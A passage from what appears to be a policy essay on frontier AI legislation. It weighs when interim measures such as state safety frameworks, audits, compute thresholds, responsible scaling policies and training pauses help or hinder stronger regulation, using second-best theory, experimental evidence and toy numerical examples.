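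| Institutions | Regular reviews, and a vote could tighten limits | Each further step needed a new treaty | The FDA had to deal with each type of device separately |
| Free-riding | Trade limits and a fund brought countries in | Neither side was sure of detecting secret tests | Hardly arose, since all sellers faced the same law |

The explanation fits well, but Pahle and colleagues developed their argument mainly from Germany and California, where climate policy became stricter. Once a policy has succeeded, it is easy to find barriers that were lowered along the way. A fairer test is to say in advance which barriers an AI law should lower, then check whether it does.

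The state laws already limit free-riding fairly well inside the United States because they apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, so a company can't escape them by moving its office to Texas. They do nothing about the fear of foreign rivals. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that competition with China is the argument he hears against safety rules. New York has gone furthest on institutions, since its office can consider new reporting requirements without another vote.

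The largest gap between AI and climate policy is on cost. The climate sequence worked partly because public money made clean technology cheaper, so strict rules were later less expensive to meet. The closest equivalent in AI would be better safety tests and cheaper safeguards, but the state laws mostly impose duties and do little to fund the research these require. If there is still no affordable way to show that a model is safe, a licensing law will look as expensive in 2030 as it does now.

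Of the measures in the state laws, the Illinois audits are the most likely to create winners, because auditing firms will earn money from them from 2028. Those firms will have a reason to defend the law and ask other states to copy it. But like the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, they will have little reason to support a public body that does the same work. If Meckling and colleagues are right about how early winners shape later policy, the Illinois audits are more likely to lead to audits in other states than to a regulator that can block a model's release.

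## When does a transitional standard approve bad policies or reject good ones?

A legislator who votes for Illinois's audits because they should lead to something better is applying a transitional standard. Even if she understands the politics well, she may approve a rule that does harm until the rest of it is enacted, or reject a useful one because it doesn't resemble the regime she wants. Most such mistakes come from shortcuts, such as counting the features a rule shares with that regime or checking only whether it moves in that direction. She can correct these mistakes and still judge policies by what they lead to.

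### Half of a good regime

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) why part of a good arrangement can be worse than none of it. A market economy is efficient only if it meets a set of conditions, such as competition among sellers and prices that include the harm production does to other people. They proved that if an economy can't meet one of these conditions, the best arrangement still available will generally depart from others too. So an economy that breaks two conditions can do better than one that breaks only one.

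A hypothetical steelmaker can sell Q units at a price of 10 − Q each. Each unit costs 2 to make and causes another 4 in pollution damage, so the ideal output is 4 units, where the price of 6 just covers both. A monopolist that pays no pollution tax earns (8 − Q) × Q, which is highest at exactly 4 units. Competition without a tax would push the price down to 2 and output up to 8 units. The value of the steel to its buyers, minus the costs of production and pollution, is 8 under the monopoly and 0 under competition, so breaking up the monopoly makes things worse unless lawmakers also tax the pollution.

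Barrett uses the term "combinatorial complexity" for the same pattern in institutions of every kind, where the effects of one institution depend on the norms and other institutions around it. A criminal law that clashes too sharply with social norms can reinforce the behaviour it forbids. A colour-blind rule may look just by itself but entrench racial inequalities that other institutions produced.

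The same could happen with a compute threshold and government inspections. The table gives invented values for each combination.

| | No inspections | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 0 | 1 |
| Threshold | −1 | 5 |

With only the threshold, developers fill in forms that nobody checks, and some redesign their training to stay below the threshold. With only inspections, inspectors visit the developers they happen to have heard of and catch a few problems. With both, inspectors know where to go and what each developer has promised. The separate effects add up to 0, so all of the 5 comes from combining the two measures.

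Someone who counted how many features of the fuller regime the threshold has would call it halfway to that regime, even though it makes things worse. But someone who looked only at its immediate effect would reject it and might never reach 5.

In this example, a compute threshold and inspections are worth 5 together, while the threshold alone is worth −1 and inspections alone are worth 1. If we ignore how long each stage lasts, starting with the threshold has an expected value of 5p − (1 − p), where p is the chance that inspections follow. This is positive if p is above one in six. Starting with inspections has an expected value of 5q + (1 − q), where q is the chance that a threshold follows. If q is 50%, that value is 3, and p would have to be about 67% for starting with the threshold to match it. A sponsor who argues that we have to start somewhere therefore still needs to explain why the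 threshold should come first.

The theorem doesn't show that partial reforms usually fail. Barrett accepts the economist Herbert Simon's idea that complex systems are often "nearly decomposable", meaning that in the short run each part works more or less independently of the others. If this were false of society, nobody could predict the effect of any reform. A critic who cites the theorem against a threshold should therefore identify the interaction that would cause harm. A rule that requires 20 companies to report their addresses may have no such interaction.

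Lawmakers can avoid this problem by starting the duties and the checks on them at the same time. Illinois will do this with its safety frameworks and audits, whereas California requires only frameworks. Where only the threshold can pass, its sponsors could include a clause that suspends the duties if the state hasn't hired any inspectors by a set date. But companies that dislike the duties would then have a reason to lobby against the inspectors' budget.

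### Support that a weak rule uses up

A weak rule can also make a strong one harder to pass, because voters and legislators who wanted action may feel they have gotten it. Even if no stronger bill had any chance of passing, a weak rule may reassure people who are still in danger, so that they take fewer precautions.

AI safety advocates argued about both dangers in October 2023, a month after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign for companies and governments to adopt that condition. He also argued that officials could enact a scaling policy but would have to guess what a call to "pause" required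 of them.

Holden Karnofsky, who had spent months promoting such policies, wrote in *We're not ready* that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. He expected few people to agree to an immediate pause, but thought that even those who considered the danger remote could accept one that would begin only if the danger appeared. He considered that agreement worth having even if the first conditions were too weak, because people could revise them later.

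*Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, by a member of European and international AI standards committees, called the policies misleading. Anthropic's policy described some dangers as "unlikely" without saying whether that meant one in ten or one in a thousand. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, expect a reactor design to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. The critique warned that policymakers would hear that companies had the risks under control when nobody had measured them, and that companies would then promote the same weak policies as a model for legislation. It proposed calling the policies "voluntary safety commitments" and opening each one with a statement that the company couldn't show the policy was sufficient.

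Even supporters of responsible scaling policies could mean very different things by a good policy. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Paul Christiano, whose research organisation had helped to develop the idea, said he expected the policies to help bring about effective regulation. He thought that a very good policy might cut the risk tenfold. When a reader objected, he explained that he was imagining international regulation that included the policies' conditions. The reader ended up at about a 1.25-fold reduction. If the risk of catastrophe were 20%, Christiano's figure would bring it down to 2% and the reader's to 16%. Neither figure is an estimate of what a company's voluntary promise would achieve, though a busy official could easily read it as one.

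Karnofsky accepted that governments might treat companies' policies as sufficient or copy them into law. But he argued that if the public wanted much stricter rules than companies did, legislators would treat those policies as a minimum. If the public didn't, he thought a conditional promise to pause would still be better than nothing.

Three years later, there is some evidence for both sides. The state laws make large developers publish safety frameworks much like the scaling policies, so the voluntary version helped prepare the way for legislation. But legislators copied the form without setting a minimum standard, which is close to what the critics feared. The promise to pause also weakened before any legislature could build on it. As a later comment on *RSPs are pauses done right* points out, under Anthropic's first policy, other companies' dangerous models would not excuse its own. The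 second version let Anthropic consider weaker safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability first, and the 2026 revision went further.

#### What experiments have found

The best evidence that weak measures reduce support for strong ones comes from environmental policy. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, ran six experiments on a cheap default that enrols households in green electricity unless they opt out. Fewer people supported a carbon tax when they could also choose the default. This effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the default would achieve and made the tax seem less costly, though people still supported the default.

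Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019) tested an even closer parallel to AI companies' promises in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* They told voters, activists and government officials about companies' modest voluntary efforts to protect the environment. All three groups became less supportive of strict government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

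These experiments recorded what people said soon after reading about a policy, but campaigns last for years, and accidents can revive interest in regulation. The experiments also concerned pollution, which voters understand better than frontier AI. Still, the results are some evidence that policies can falsely reassure people, and they support the critics' proposal that companies admit what their policies leave undone.

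#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Most of the leading American developers signed together, and Malhotra and colleagues found the largest effect in a similar situation.

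Trump probably wouldn't have signed a stricter law even without the accord. Two weeks before the accord was signed, Axios reported that he had rejected AI guardrails and said that the only guardrail needed was a strong, smart president. The accord more plausibly reduced support for a stricter law in Congress, because a member who is unsure about the FRONTIER Act's compulsory verifiers can now say that the companies have already agreed to auditors.

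Events over the next two months don't settle the matter. New York opened its registration portal, and Representative Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws survive a federal one. But both efforts had begun before the accord, so they show only that it didn't stop existing work. Later lobbying will be better evidence. Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national rules. The critics will have a strong case if the company now tells Congress that the accord makes such rules unnecessary, but if it keeps asking for them, the accord may have done little political harm.

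The accord could still reassure customers falsely if, say, an auditor checked only whether a company's board committee met.

None of this justifies opposing every weak measure. Karnofsky disliked the idea of fighting real improvements on the grounds that people might mistake them for enough, and the experiments suggest a remedy that doesn't sacrifice those improvements. Supporters should say what a measure leaves undone whenever they praise it, and keep a named stronger bill in front of legislators.

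Some critics of the scaling policies also wanted supporters to say publicly that a well-enforced pause would be better. One reply compared this to making climate scientists endorse the end of capitalism, and argued that experts shouldn't have to back policies they don't think would work in practice. But an expert can say that a pause would work if governments enforced it, and still recommend something else because they won't. Saying both would show legislators how far the recommended policy falls short.

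### Right direction, too late

Illinois's audits begin on 1 January 2028, 18 months after July 2026. The models auditors examine then may be very different from those legislators had in mind when they voted.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. Two later estimates, in the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), put the doubling time at about four months.

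| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.6 | About 6-fold |
| 4 months | 4.5 | About 23-fold |
| 89 days | 6.2 | About 70-fold |

At the middle rate, if a system could handle 16-hour tasks in July 2026, its successor in January 2028 could handle tasks of about 360 hours, or nine working weeks.

This is an extrapolation, and even the recent part of the trend is hard to check. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current test set has too few long tasks, and one model had already reached that level by spring 2026. The trend could also slow if computing power or training data ran short. And a model that can complete longer tasks isn't necessarily more dangerous, since it could get much better at writing accounting software without becoming any more useful to a terrorist. But even at the slowest rate in the table,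 the auditors will be checking systems far more capable than those that existed when the bill passed.

A transitional standard based only on the direction of change can overlook whether the change comes in time. The audits make independent oversight more likely and bring it closer, so they count as progress in Barrett's sense, but the oversight can still come too late. If the audits last for 20 years, losing the first 18 months matters little unless those months include an irreversible disaster.

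People who disagree about interim measures often disagree about how many more chances lawmakers will get to legislate. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* asked for evidence that any industry had turned a weak first version into a strong one within five years. In aviation, that had taken decades and many crashes. A commenter on the critique expected AI's growing economic importance to keep creating opportunities to legislate.

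The Montreal Protocol meets the critic's challenge, since governments took only five years to replace its requirement to halve CFCs with a plan to end their use. But that treaty bound its members, while the scaling policies were voluntary. The reply has held up well so far on the number of chances to legislate. Since 2023, American lawmakers have debated frontier AI almost continuously, and three states have passed laws. But none of those laws lets anyone stop a dangerous model, so these chances haven't yet produced the strongest rules.

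Illinois needs time to agree on audit standards, but its law could set audits to begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer reports a model with a listed dangerous ability, whichever comes first. If people disagreed about whether a model had the ability, audits would still begin by the fixed date. A company's pledge that depends entirely on that judgment has no such deadline. State officials could also start with a simple check that needs no new science, such as whether each developer is following the framework it has already published elsewhere.

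### Measures with no place in the final regime

A mature licensing regime would let developers train new models under supervision, with no general ban on training. Someone who judged policies by how closely they resembled that regime would therefore reject a temporary pause, even one that gave officials time to set the regime up. Without a pause, the agency would have to hire inspectors and write tests while companies released new models every few weeks, and it might never catch up.

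In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the companies carried on. A comment on *RSPs are pauses done right* later that year said that much of the hoped-for standards work had started anyway, but was now "racing the un-paused technology".

Hubinger objected that hardly anyone could say when such a pause should end. One reply was that it should end when scientists understood much better how to build advanced AI without a large risk of extinction, but nobody could yet turn that condition into a test. A pause without a test for ending it is politically fragile, though the condition may be the right one. Legislators can at least decide in advance whether the pause lapses or continues if the evidence is still unclear on its last day.

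A pause could also backfire if, as Karnofsky worried, it banned large training runs but left companies free to collect chips and improve their methods. If computing grows fourfold a year, which is Kumar and Manning's central estimate, and training efficiency improves threefold a year, two years of both would multiply developers' effective computing power by 16 × 9 = 144. When the ban ended, a single training run could make the whole jump. Without a ban, models might reach the same level by then, but officials would see several weaker models first and might notice early signs of trouble. The pause would therefore have to produce enough safety research to make up for the lost warnings. Halting the growth in computing as well would reduce the jump to ninefold.

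Karnofsky reached opposite verdicts on two partial pauses because their details differed, though he had little confidence in either verdict. He thought a moratorium passed by Congress with broad public support would probably be good, even if it did nothing about chips and began with weak enforcement, because it would show other countries that America took the danger seriously. He thought a pause made by executive order, with patchy enforcement and a good chance that the next president would cancel it, would be bad.

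Another reply to Hubinger ranked a strict international pause above good scaling policies, and good scaling policies well above a pause by one company. This ranking fits Lipsey and Lancaster's theory of the second best. If a worldwide pause is the best policy but isn't available, the most similar available policy may be worse than a completely different kind of policy.

The best available policy is sometimes more radical than the ideal one. Ronzoni (2018), in *On Being Radical for Non-Ideal Reasons*, questions the usual assumption that people who can't have the ideal should settle for something closer to the status quo. Her example is someone whose ideal is a social democracy that balances equality with market freedoms. If market forces always escape democratic control in the end, that balance can't last, so this person may reasonably support a more anti-capitalist society than her ideal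 and accept losing some freedom she values.

An ideal regulator might judge each model separately and let developers publish the weights of the safe ones. But if companies can hide test results and the regulator has too few staff to notice, those judgments will often be wrong. A flat ban on publishing the weights of any model above a certain capability might then work better, although it would also block some harmless models and useful research. Such a ban is stricter than the ideal policy and further from what most countries do now.

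This reasoning can be abused, because almost any severe measure looks justified if one assumes that every milder one will fail. Ronzoni does not claim that the radical option is right in general, and her readers pointed out that it may be less likely to succeed. Supporters of the flat ban should therefore show that case-by-case decisions do go wrong, and say what would make the ban unnecessary, such as a regulator that could reproduce a company's tests.

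### A series of acceptable steps

Lawmakers can also take a series of steps that each look like an improvement and end up with a result none of them wanted. If one person judged every step by the same complete standard and never made a mistake, the series couldn't leave her worse off than when she started. In practice, people ignore effects too small to notice, and the people judging change from one step to the next.

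The philosopher Warren Quinn described the problem of small effects in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990). A man wears a device that gives him a constant electric current. Each week he may turn it up by one setting for $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he accepts every time. Eventually he is in so much pain that he would give back all the money to return to the start.

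Exemptions from an AI law could work in the same way. Imagine that officials grant ten exemptions, one a year. Each saves companies 0.5 units of cost and raises the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, too little for any study to detect, so the officials record the added risk as zero. If the disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, each exemption adds 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 unit of expected harm. After ten years the officials have recorded a gain of 5 units, but counting the expected harm turns that into a loss of 5.

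Officials would have a better chance of noticing if, every few years, they compared the current law with the original as well as with last year's version. When California's Department of Technology considers a higher compute threshold, for instance, it could list every model that all the increases since 2025 have exempted and test a few. The original law may have been too strict, so the comparison shouldn't automatically favour it.

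Early steps can also make later ones cheaper. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh gives the example of street cameras. Once a city has paid to install them for one purpose, using them to record and identify everyone costs little extra. A government might similarly require data centres to report very large training runs, then smaller ones, and then what individual customers do with their models. Each extension might catch some criminals and would cost little, because the reporting system would already exist. But few of the people who supported the first step would have voted for general surveillance of computing.

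A series of policy changes can go wrong even if everyone understands the effects, because different majorities may approve different steps. For example, three legislators start with a law requiring developers to publish incident reports. They later consider adding audits by private firms, then moving the audits to a state agency, and finally dropping the audits and making the reports confidential.

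| Legislator | Preferences, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Dislikes audits, especially private ones | Original law, confidential reports, agency audits, private audits |
| Likes private audits, distrusts the agency | Private audits, original law, confidential reports, agency audits |
| Wants the agency to do the audits | Agency audits, private audits, original law, confidential reports |

The three legislators replace the original law with private audits, then with agency audits, and then with confidential reports, each time by two votes to one. A majority considered each change an improvement, but the state ends up with confidential reports and no audits, which all three legislators like less than the original law.

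The legislators could still vote unanimously to restore it, so the result lasts only if something blocks them. A governor who likes the confidential version might veto the change, or companies used to secrecy might persuade one legislator to protect it. Legislators who expected the last vote might also have refused to take the first step. The possibility that a series of steps ends badly is therefore a weak argument against the first one, unless the critic can say who would vote for each later step and why nobody could reverse them.

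The sponsors of the private audits could have prevented the bad outcome by adding one clause to their bill that would restore the original law if a later legislature abolished the audits. A later majority could repeal that clause too, but it would have to vote openly for secrecy instead of getting it through a bill to end the audits.
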